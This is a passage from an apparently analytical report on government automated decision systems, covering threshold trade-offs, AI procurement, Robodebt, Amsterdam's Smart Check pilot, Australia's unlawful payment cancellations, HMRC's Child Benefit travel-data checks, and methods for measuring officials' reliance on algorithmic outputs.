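The threshold turns a score into a decision about whom to investigate. For example, an agency might pay 100,000 claims, 2,000 of them wrongly. It does not know which, so it scores them all and investigates those above a threshold. In this example, an investigation always establishes the truth, and the agency is considering two thresholds for the same model.

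| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Wrongly paid claims found | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Precision (found ÷ flagged) | 20% | 10% |
| Share of the 2,000 wrongly paid claims found | 50% | 75% |
| Wrongly paid claims missed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Correct claims investigated | 4,000 | 13,500 |

Neither threshold is more accurate in any simple sense. With the lower one, the agency investigates 10,000 more claims and finds that 500 of them, or one in 20, were wrongly paid. That is better than picking claims at random, which would find one in 50. But for each additional wrong payment it finds, the agency also investigates 19 people who have done nothing wrong.

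Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on values that the model does not contain. If each investigation costs the agency 100 and an average wrong payment is 3,000, the additional work costs 1 million and recovers 1.5 million, so the lower threshold looks sensible. But 9,500 more correct claimants would lose a day's work finding documents or wait for a delayed payment. If that is counted as a cost of 100 per person, the total cost rises to 1.95 million and the higher threshold looks better. A statistician can fill in the table, but someone with political responsibility should decide how much a claimant's lost day counts for.

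France has scored benefit recipients for fraud risk since 2010. Officials flag more than 100,000 people a year for special investigation, nearly seven in ten of them because of a high score. Investigators can visit homes unannounced, question neighbours and search bank records, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*.

Many offices set the threshold according to staffing, investigating as many of the top-ranked cases as their staff can handle, as the manager did in Nadia's case. Hiring more investigators lowers the threshold and exposes more people to investigation, even though the law and the model stay the same. The only record of this choice may be a number in a settings file, with no reasons given.

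The same thing happens when an agency uses a ranking to hand out something scarce. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyses a rule under which policymakers sort people into ranked categories and the agency serves each category in turn until the budget runs out. Everyone in the categories above that point gets the resource, and everyone in the categories below it gets nothing. In the category where the budget runs out, each person's chance is the number of units left divided by the number of people in that category.

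Suppose 1,000 people need homes, 200 of them in the high-need category and 800 in the lower one. They are split evenly between two groups, with 150 of the high-need people in group A and 50 in group B. With 600 homes, all the high-need people get one and the others have a 50 percent chance, so 65 percent of group A and 55 percent of group B can expect a home. If a budget cut reduces the supply to 200 homes, the figures fall to 30 and 10 percent. Members of group A were about 1.2 times as likely as members of group B to get a home, and are now three times as likely, although the ranking is the same and there is no discrimination within either category. This result follows from the rule and is not a finding about any real housing office. A policymaker could soften the cut-off by reserving a share of the homes for each category, but some high-need people would then miss out on homes that went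 to people in less need.

### What the official sees

Somebody also has to decide how the output appears on an official's screen. In Nadia's case, the screen showed a recommendation of 400. The designer could have added a note that the software had divided a yearly total by twelve because it had no monthly figures. The caseworker might well then have checked the employer's letter.

Developers or suppliers probably make most of these choices, but there is little direct evidence. In their study of Canada's register, Das and colleagues mention two tools that required such choices. Someone had to decide which "essential details" one tool highlights for officers who assess applications to hire temporary foreign workers, and which "pre-determined areas of concern" the other picks out in security screening.

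Other systems affect which cases staff handle first and how closely they review them. Das and colleagues' study of the US inventory describes three such models at the Social Security Administration. One finds disability claims likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them quickly, and the other two flag claims with a high likelihood of error for closer review.

Talbert points out that when officials have to work through a digital system, its design also shapes the administrative record that a court later examines. If a form has no field for doubts about the income figure, the judge may never learn that the official had any. If the agency doesn't keep old versions of its screens, it may be impossible to reconstruct what the official saw at the time.

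### Who does the building

Das and colleagues report that agencies described 34.1 percent of systems in the 2025 US inventory as developed in-house, 37.3 percent as developed by contractors and 26.1 percent as a combination. They also report that 43.3 percent of systems in Canada's register were developed in-house, 38.1 percent came from outside vendors and 6.1 percent were open-source. Microsoft supplied 46 of the 409 Canadian systems, or about three in ten of those from vendors.

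The US share for combinations more than doubled from 11.7 percent in 2024 to 2025, but joint development itself may not have grown that much, because about a fifth of the 2024 answers were blank, against under 3 percent in 2025, and the wording of the options changed. All these percentages are shares of systems, not of the people they affect.

Knowing whether a system is labelled "in-house" or "external" is of little help in working out who controls it, because different organisations can control different aspects of it. Policy staff may write every rule in a system that a contractor codes. An in-house team may build its tool on a commercial language model that the supplier can change without the team's permission. When one Canadian agency's chatbot, CANChat, spread to several other departments, each could have called it in-house or external with some justification.

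Contract terms are a better guide to who controls a system than the label "contractor development". *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) draws on interviews about US defence purchasing, in which commercial suppliers said they normally license their software for a limited time and number of users. Many keep their methods as trade secrets because a patent would make them public. But when the Department of Defense pays for development, it can claim much wider rights, in some cases enough to share the software with others for government purposes. An inventory would describe both arrangements as contractor development. To know who controls a system, a reader would need to know who approves the rules, who holds the code, and who can change either.

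### Why agencies buy, and what they can learn

Many agencies buy automated decision systems because they cannot build their own. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and five of the cities had no capacity to develop their own AI. Cost was another reason to buy, since employees saw themselves as stewards of residents' taxes and some tools were very cheap. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. Suppliers mostly promote their tools as a way to save time, and one advertised a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time".

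For a large purchase, a city publishes its requirements, suppliers submit proposals, and staff score them and negotiate a contract. This gives the city several chances to ask how a system works. Johnson and colleagues found many ways around it:

- Employees can buy tools below a certain price on a government card, and many AI subscriptions fall below it.
- Free and donated tools may not go through any purchasing review. Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift".
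- A city can "piggyback" on another government's contract, often without renegotiating the terms.
- Suppliers add AI features to software that the city already uses.

In one city, the IT department had little way of knowing what other departments bought below the limit. An employee there used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the supplier. The researchers conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal process, but they base this on what a small number of employees in mostly large cities told them, not on a count of purchases. A system that calculates benefits for a whole city would usually be too expensive to buy with a government card, so the shortcuts may matter most for cheap, general-purpose tools, such as those staff use to summarise case files.

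The formal purchasing process does not guarantee answers either. Cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind the supplier's paywall, and several employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. One city had trouble reaching a supplier and discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. Suppliers often cited intellectual property when they refused to provide models, training data or separate accuracy figures for different demographic groups. One supplier told Rebecca (a pseudonym), an IT director, that basic performance information was "proprietary". Her city required approval from an AI review, and she refused the purchase. Reviewers elsewhere could not block purchases, and many went ahead without the information.

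Suppliers' written disclosures have similar gaps. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed copies of a 23-question form that US state and local governments ask AI suppliers to fill in. Of these, 22 gave little or no relevant information about training data. One supplier wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Performance results were missing from 21 forms, 18 of which named or alluded to a measure but gave no number. Another supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. The form is voluntary and usually public, so a supplier might tell a serious buyer more in private.

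The researchers also interviewed suppliers, who gave two main reasons for not sharing information. The first was that anything they send to a government may become public under freedom of information law and reach a competitor. The second was that many of them build their products on models from companies such as OpenAI and do not know what data those companies used.

The first reason is a fair one for withholding a supplier's methods but a weak one for withholding a tool's error rates, since a buyer can learn how often the tool fails without learning how to copy it. The second is harder to get around, because a city can't get information that its supplier doesn't have.

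Performance figures alone would not be enough for a department to judge a supplier's system. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked suppliers for such figures but did not know which values were good enough.

A right to audit would let a city run its own tests. The GovAI Coalition, the network of governments behind the form, publishes contract language that lets buyers monitor and audit a system's performance. Most of the cities planned to adopt the coalition's templates only in part, and when an employee accepts a supplier's standard terms online, the city's clauses do not apply. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes a stronger contract for systems in public spaces. The contract would give the city and independent reviewers access to data, models, logs and past documentation, extend the review to important subcontractors, and name the office that can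 pause the system. A small city may have too little bargaining power to get these terms, but a group of cities that insisted on the same terms would have more.

### Robodebt as a failure of design

Robodebt's central flaw was the rule that officials told the software to apply. Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, developed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the commission's report, explains that the department relied heavily on income averaging. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax data gave only a yearly total, as in Nadia's claim.

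Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, and claims no benefit during that time. They then lose the job, spend the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit and correctly report no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so they appear to have earned A$1,000 in each one and to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefit.

If the benefit falls by half of any income above A$200 a fortnight, using the averaged income reduces each payment by A$400. Over 13 fortnights, the person appears to owe A$5,200 when they actually owe nothing.

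The calculation gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many benefit recipients' earnings vary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for people without standard full-time hours and for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. He found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

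Code that implemented this rule perfectly would have passed tests against its specification. It was up to lawyers and policy staff to catch the error, and some of them did. The Department of Human Services set out the essentials of the scheme in an internal minute in June 2014, which did not identify the law as an obstacle, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. In October it told the Department of Social Services about the idea but chose to develop the proposal alone. The Department of Social Services sought its own legal advice, and in November its advisers concluded that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time, LSJ reports. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging until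 November 2019.

Poor communication was only part of the problem. In her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". She described a rushed launch, little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and public servants who went to great lengths to satisfy ministers who wanted savings. She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

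Many of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would improve the record of design choices. Proposals to ministers would have to state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on this. Departments would document the assumptions behind expected savings so that the finance department could test them. Technical specifications would show how the software excludes people the agency means to leave out of a compliance scheme. The agency would consult front-line staff on the design and make its business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

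Publishing the rule might have exposed Robodebt early, since anyone who knew how casual workers are paid could have spotted the flaw in income averaging. Internal paperwork offers less protection when the officials who write it want to hide a problem. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions, including their technical side. Such audits would rely less on a department's own account of its system.

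## Who tests, changes and stops the systems once they are in use

A public body has six main ways to control a running ADM system, and each should leave a record that an outsider can check, because an auditor who arrives years after the system's launch can examine only what the agency kept. If nobody saved an old version of the software, for example, the auditor cannot rerun the decisions it produced.

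| Control | Record it should leave |
|---|---|
| Testing before launch | The test cases, the result the law requires in each, the software's result, and the name of whoever accepted any failures |
| Permission to change rules | A signed request for each change, with the reason and an assessment of the risks |
| Version log | A dated copy of the code, rules and thresholds in force at any time |
| Error monitoring | Regular figures on wrong outcomes, including figures for different groups of people |
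| Independent audit | A report on a stated sample, by people who do not run the system |
| Power to suspend | A written order from a named official, and proof that the software stopped |

A tester who checks software only against its specification can miss an error in the specification itself, such as the division by twelve in Nadia's case. Checking against the statute would reveal that fault. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, advises them to test against the legislation, test again after every change, and keep checking decisions for as long as the system runs.

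National reviews show which of these records can be missing, but not how often they are missing across government. The US Government Accountability Office's 2023 review covered 20 agencies, but it examined their AI inventories rather than their test results or change logs. Two other reviews each examined one system in much more depth: the Ombudsman's 2025 investigation of Australian welfare penalties and the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), on British child benefit. Both systems were already in trouble when the reviews began, so they may not be typical.

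### Amsterdam tests a fraud model and drops it

Smart Check was a machine learning model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, a job that Amsterdam's staff had done by hand. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. According to Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city would decide after a pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

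The fullest account of the tests is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the journalists its code and documents, but data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran their tests itself and sent back totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, which largely matched the city's internal reports.

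The model scored each applicant using 15 pieces of information, not including gender or ethnic background, and sent anyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The developers had trained it on past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

Before using the model for real decisions, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table gives the original model's results by nationality.

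| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged, per 1,000 | 346 | 530 |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, per 1,000 | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The first, second and fourth rows suggest bias against applicants without Dutch citizenship. The third suggests the opposite, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, reducing the gap on one of these measures generally widens it on another. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost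 twice as likely as those with a Western one. The staff's own choices had also been biased, but against women, who were more likely than men to be wrongly investigated.

The city then retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases of Western applicants who had merited investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct the model's other biases, and one of them, against full-time parents, grew.

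From June to August 2023, the city used the retrained model on every incoming application. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag applicants with Dutch nationality than those without it, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, and the share that found a problem was barely higher than under the old process. In late November the city announced it was shelving the model.

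Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on files where half the cases deserved investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. Because the pilot replaced all manual screening with the model, the city had no figures for how staff would have treated the same applicants. If it had randomly assigned half the applications to staff, it could have compared their decisions with the model's.

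Amsterdam did much of what a careful agency should do. It tested the model without risk to applicants, measured live results for each group, and ended the pilot when the results were bad. Other agencies had done less with models already in use. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam's pilot shows that good results on past applications may not hold for new ones, though one pilot doesn't prove that a fair fraud model is impossible.

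### Australia changes the law but not the software

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia decides whether to cut or cancel payments. Until April 2022, the law required the decision-maker to reduce or cancel the payment if someone had persistently missed such tasks without a reasonable excuse. An amendment then changed the wording from "must" to "may", but DEWR failed to build the change into its software.

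Before the amendment, an official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official recorded the failure, and at the final stage of the penalties the software immediately cancelled the payment. After the amendment, the official should also have considered whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. However, officials did not consider this, and the software still cancelled the payment as soon as they recorded the failure.

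The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced this to assumptions. While the bill was still in draft, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Inside DEWR, the policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia could not produce any record of how it had assessed the change.

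Neither agency's quality checks found the problem. DEWR's software tests compared the code with its business rules, which nobody had updated. Services Australia looked for decisions that the law did not support, but its staff believed the automatic cancellations were lawful. External lawyers raised the issue in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July, almost ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman considered that DEWR knew enough to act in March and had left job seekers to bear the risk until the pause.

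By then 964 people had lost their payments under the amended provision. The other 45 of the 1,009 unlawful cancellations were made under another provision. In September 2024 the head of DEWR ordered a pause to cancellations under that provision, but nobody made sure the order took effect, and the software kept making them from October to December.

DEWR also commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the whole framework. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found most of the expected records missing or unreliable:

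- DEWR had a catalogue of more than 370 business rules but had not consistently linked them to the law.
- It had no document setting out the system's overall logic and no reliable version control.
- It could not supply any record of human decisions where the law required someone to use discretion.
- It had not always followed its own policy on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to make sure that nothing else has broken.

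Staff had to work backwards from the software to find out why the system had penalised a particular person. DEWR had found three defects that affected at least 1,326 people. Two dated from the launch in 2018 and went unnoticed for more than five years. Staff introduced the third while trying to fix one of the others.

Deloitte nevertheless calculated a "detected error rate" of less than 0.01 percent and concluded that this did not justify suspending the whole framework. The Antipoverty Centre called the figure misleading in *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government's wilful negligence*, and the arithmetic supports this. Deloitte put the system's workload at more than 640,000 cases, and the 1,326 people affected are about 0.2 percent of that. A rate below 0.01 percent requires a denominator of more than 13 million, which means counting the same people many times over the five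 years. The 1,326 also includes only people known to have been affected by three defects, and the system's records are too poor for anyone to check most decisions.

No single total covers everyone affected. When DEWR paused further penalties in March 2025, ACOSS, Australia's national council of welfare organisations, said the failures behind the new pauses affected more than 10,000 people. That figure covers more kinds of problem than the 1,009 unlawful cancellations, and some people may be counted in both.

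In September 2025, Deloitte corrected wrong citations and a faulty summary of a court case in its report. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page lists further corrections in February 2026. Deloitte maintained that the September corrections did not affect its findings. The Ombudsman, who had the first version, thought Deloitte's findings matched many of his office's own.

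In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's secretary, Duggan, promised in August 2026 to restart each paused power only once satisfied that the software and the decisions would comply with the law. Two powers resumed on 26 October, including the one that the software had kept applying despite the pause. DEWR expects to restart the rest in early 2027. A set of digital safeguards that Parliament required in 2022 was still in draft in October.

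Welfare groups objected to the restart. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) stated in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that officials had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the returning rules in one year before the pause. Most of those cancellations may have been lawful, but the number gives an idea of how many people another undetected error could affect.

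### The British tax authority drops a check

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but some keep receiving the money after they move abroad. To find them, HMRC arranged for the Home Office to match claimants against airline passenger data. The data were known to include people who had booked a flight and then cancelled, and to miss the return of anyone who flew out and came back by ferry. The Home Office warned that the data could not establish where a person lived without further enquiries.

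HMRC piloted the method between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then checked payroll tax (PAYE) records for signs that these people were still working in Britain, and removed 12 percent of them before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants, asked them for evidence and found 61 percent ineligible.

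The National Audit Office describes three changes between the pilot and the national rollout in August 2025. The most important was that HMRC moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end, after the suspension, because the experienced staff were not yet available and the temporary staff who replaced them could not make the judgments it required. HMRC also began sending a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. Finally, the Home Office search accidentally covered five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

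A workshop of operational staff, analysts and policy staff had agreed on the first two changes in May 2025. An internal audit later found that no senior official was responsible for the project and that nobody had formally assessed the risks. In July, a cross-government board gave final approval for wider use of the travel data. HMRC had presented the pilot's results to the board but had not mentioned that it was dropping the pilot's main safeguard. HMRC was not obliged to mention this, because the board's role was to approve the sharing of data, not how HMRC used them afterwards.

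HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants between August and October. According to an internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, one reason for suspending payments first was to prompt people to get in touch and confirm they were eligible.

Claimants did contact HMRC. In the week of 15 September, it handled calls equal to 4 percent of its open enquiries, and two weeks later, 13 percent. But its targets covered ineligible claims and money saved, not claimants' experience, and complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October, but in the week of 20 October it opened 5,240 enquiries, the most of any week. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

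The estimated error rate changed greatly as HMRC worked through the cases. The following figures come from a letter to MPs by HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026).

| | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Still open | Ineligible, as a share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
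| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

On the latest count, about 61 percent of the people whose cases HMRC has closed were entitled to the money it had suspended. Earlier reports made the exercise look much worse because eligible people tended to prove their entitlement quickly and so made up most of the early results. By January, HMRC had found just under 5 percent of the claimants non-compliant, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026).

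The final figure may overstate how many people were ineligible. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply and presumed they had left the country, but some may have been eligible and never seen the letter. The number found ineligible has fallen slightly since February as claimants have asked HMRC to reconsider, and Marks expects it may fall a little further.

The missing PAYE check accounts for only part of the damage. In the autumn, HMRC trained its new staff to do a simplified version of the check, which led it to restore 5,327 payments automatically. About 9,000 other eligible people would have lost their payments even if HMRC had done the simplified check at the start, though the original check might have identified more of them. To compare the pilot fairly with the rollout, the National Audit Office included the people whom the PAYE check had removed from the pilot. It found that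 54 percent of the pilot's matches were ineligible, against 38 percent in the rollout. HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The longer travel period may also have contributed.

The failure was worst in Northern Ireland, where 744 of the 826 people investigated, or 90 percent, turned out to be eligible. Residents can fly out of Northern Ireland and return through the Republic of Ireland, crossing a land border where nobody records them. The pilot had not revealed this problem, though results broken down by region might have.

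HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment by hand. If that is correct, safeguards limited to fully automated decisions would not have applied, even though a data match led to nearly 24,000 suspensions.

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026. It moved the PAYE check back to the beginning, added ferry and Channel Tunnel data, and gave claimants a month to respond before any suspension. At first it took on no more than 50 new cases a week. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, and in nearly half of the closed cases the claimant was ineligible. Marks presents this as an improvement on 39 percent, but only about one case in six had closed, and the first rollout's early results were a poor guide to its final ones. The National Audit Office supports continuing. HMRC estimates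 that the first rollout saved £60 million, and the auditors objected to how HMRC managed it, not to the use of travel data.

### Why governments cancel systems

For *Automating Public Services*, a study published by the charity Carnegie UK, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns in a larger number of failures. Between February and September 2020, they asked experts in several countries about systems that governments had paused or cancelled, and searched news reports, official documents and websites for more. They found 61, of which 33 were in North America, 21 in Europe including the UK, and seven in Australia and New Zealand. They then studied 12 in detail and interviewed 23 people.

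In 31 of the 61 cases, governments cancelled a system after putting it into use. They cancelled nine more after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition, so in some of these there may never have been a system to cancel.

The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to contribute to each decision, and most systems had more than one.

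| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Purchasing or ownership | 6 |
| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Doubts about whether the system worked were more than twice as common as official concern about privacy or fairness. This may partly reflect what governments are willing to admit, since it is easier to say that a tool was not useful than to say that it was discriminatory. Outside pressure mattered most once a system was running. Of the 31 systems that governments cancelled after putting them into use, 17 had attracted critical or investigative media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review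 or legal challenge.

The study probably overstates the role of journalists and courts and understates that of routine internal checks, because a search of news reports easily finds a system that a newspaper exposed but may miss one that a manager switched off without leaving a public record. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, and say they partly wanted to see what the public can easily find out.

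The list also can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many systems the same governments were running. The 31 cancellations after launch would be about 6 percent of 500 systems, but only 0.06 percent of 50,000. Even a correct percentage would measure cancellations rather than failures. Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check after three months because its monitoring worked, while Australia's software unlawfully cancelled payments for more than two years and would have counted as a success throughout that time.

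The three cases above have the same problem. Journalists and auditors wrote about them at length because something had gone wrong or because a city was unusually open. Agencies that run a routine, accurate payment calculator rarely get that attention. To estimate how often systems fail, an auditor would have to draw a random sample from a complete list and examine every system in the sample, including those that nobody has complained about.

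## How officials' reliance is measured in daily work

After the travel-data match in Britain, HMRC's staff made every Child Benefit suspension by hand. When an official must act before the software's output affects anyone, the harm from a wrong output depends on how readily the official follows it. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of cases in which officials depart from the output. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors in Poland's job centres changed the software's classification of an unemployed person in only 0.58 percent of cases.

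Such a low rate could mean that counsellors defer to the software, or that they assess everyone independently and nearly always agree with it.

### From agreement to reliance

To measure reliance, a researcher has to compare the decisions officials make when they can see the software's output with those they make on similar cases when they can't. In the second group, the software still produces an output, and the researcher checks afterwards how often it matches the official's decision.

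Suppose officials match the output in 90 percent of cases without seeing it and in 95 percent when they do. In ten cases out of every hundred they would have decided differently from the software, and seeing the output removed half of those disagreements. The net switching rate expresses this as a formula:

net switching rate = (agreement with the output shown − agreement without it) ÷ (1 − agreement without it)

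The switching rate here is (0.95 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90), or 50 percent. The same 95 percent agreement can occur with very different switching rates.

| Agreement without the output | Agreement with the output shown | Net switching rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0% |
| 90% | 95% | 50% |
| 80% | 95% | 75% |
| 50% | 95% | 90% |

If an agency publishes only its 95 percent agreement rate, outsiders cannot tell which row it belongs in. The change in agreement is "net" because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If seeing the output moves officials towards it in eight cases out of a hundred and away from it in three, agreement rises by five points, although eleven decisions have changed. The net change can be negative if officials who see the output match it less often than they would have otherwise.

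Some officials agree with a tool because they reach the same judgment on their own. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed a child protection worker in the United States who could usually tell from a family's history when the tool would give a very high risk score. This worker's agreement rate would be high even if the worker never saw the scores.

Once a system is in daily use, agencies have difficulty finding out what officials would have decided without its output. An agency can ask officials to enter a provisional decision before they see the output, but that takes time and may make them more careful than usual. It can also run the software on files decided before the system was introduced and count how often the output matches the officials' decisions, but the law, the workload or the mix of claimants may have changed since. Hiding the output from randomly chosen officials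 avoids these problems, but few agencies have reason to do it outside a trial.

### Right and wrong outputs

A switching rate still doesn't show whether the tool improved decisions, because officials should follow its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. The table shows two invented offices that each make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with the same software. The software's output is right in 900 cases and wrong in 100, and the two offices would have made the same decisions as each other without it.

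| | Either office, output hidden | Office A, output shown | Office B, output shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials match a right output (of 900) | 860 | 890 | 870 |
| Officials match a wrong output (of 100) | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Net switching towards right outputs | – | 75% | 25% |
| Net switching towards wrong outputs | – | 33% | 67% |
| Correct decisions | 920 | 930 | 890 |

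Both offices have a 95 percent agreement rate and a 50 percent switching rate overall. With the software, office A makes ten more correct decisions and office B makes thirty fewer. Office B may be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when other information shows that it is wrong. Nadia's caseworker did this when she accepted the 400 even though the employer's letter was in the bundle.

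To split the cases this way, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong, which is much harder for a risk score than for a payment calculation. A malfunction can help. If an agency discovers that its tool displayed miscalculated scores for some months, and it can recalculate them, researchers can check whether staff followed the faulty scores as readily as the correct ones. But even a correctly calculated score may be a poor measure of a particular person's risk.

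### The outcome nobody sees

Researchers can seldom just count mistakes, because they see only the result of the decision that was made. In bail cases, a judge must release a defendant before trial or keep them in jail, and a tool predicts whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or face a new arrest. The court learns what happens when a defendant is released, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. The same gap exists when a child protection office closes a referral without investigating, or a job centre refuses someone a training course.

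*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures how often judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city overrode a tool's recommendations to release or detain defendants. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and recommended detention for anyone with a 6 on the new-arrest score. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall. Reporting only the overall agreement rate of 82 percent would hide the fact that judges rejected most of the recommendations to detain.

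The number of overrides also depends on how the researchers defined detention. They classed a defendant as detained if the judge set money bail and the defendant did not pay it. Some of the "overrides" of release recommendations may therefore be cases where the judge expected the defendant to go home, but the defendant could not afford bail.

The data allow a rough estimate of reliance. The new-arrest score is based on a more detailed score from 0 to 30, which the judges did not see directly. Defendants just below and just above the cut-off for recommending detention are much alike, but the share released is nearly 14 percentage points lower just above it. That is about 16 percent of the average release rate, so the change in recommendation seems to have led judges to detain roughly one in six defendants they would otherwise have released. The estimate measures the effect of switching the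 recommendation from "release" to "detain"; it doesn't measure the effect of giving judges a recommendation where they had none. The displayed score also changes from 5 to 6 at the cut-off, so the recommendation may not account for the whole drop.

It is harder to tell whether the judges were right to override the tool. Among the people they released, those the tool had recommended detaining were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than those it had recommended releasing. This difference doesn't show whether the overrides were mistakes, because the two groups had different risks to begin with and the judges chose whom to release from each. As a check, Angelova and colleagues tried two extreme assumptions, first that none of the detained defendants would have offended or missed court if released, then that all of them would have. They found that anywhere from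 0 to 98 percent of the judges could be doing worse than the tool.

Their own method narrows the range by using the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. It works in three steps:

1. For a judge who releases, say, 80 percent of defendants, they imagine the tool releasing the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Holding the release rate fixed separates poor prediction from mere strictness.
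2. They estimate how many of those low scorers would have offended or missed court if all of them had gone free. Suppose that judges who release 80 percent of this group see 12 percent go wrong, and judges who release 90 percent see 13 percent. Extending the line to 100 percent gives an estimate of 14 percent.
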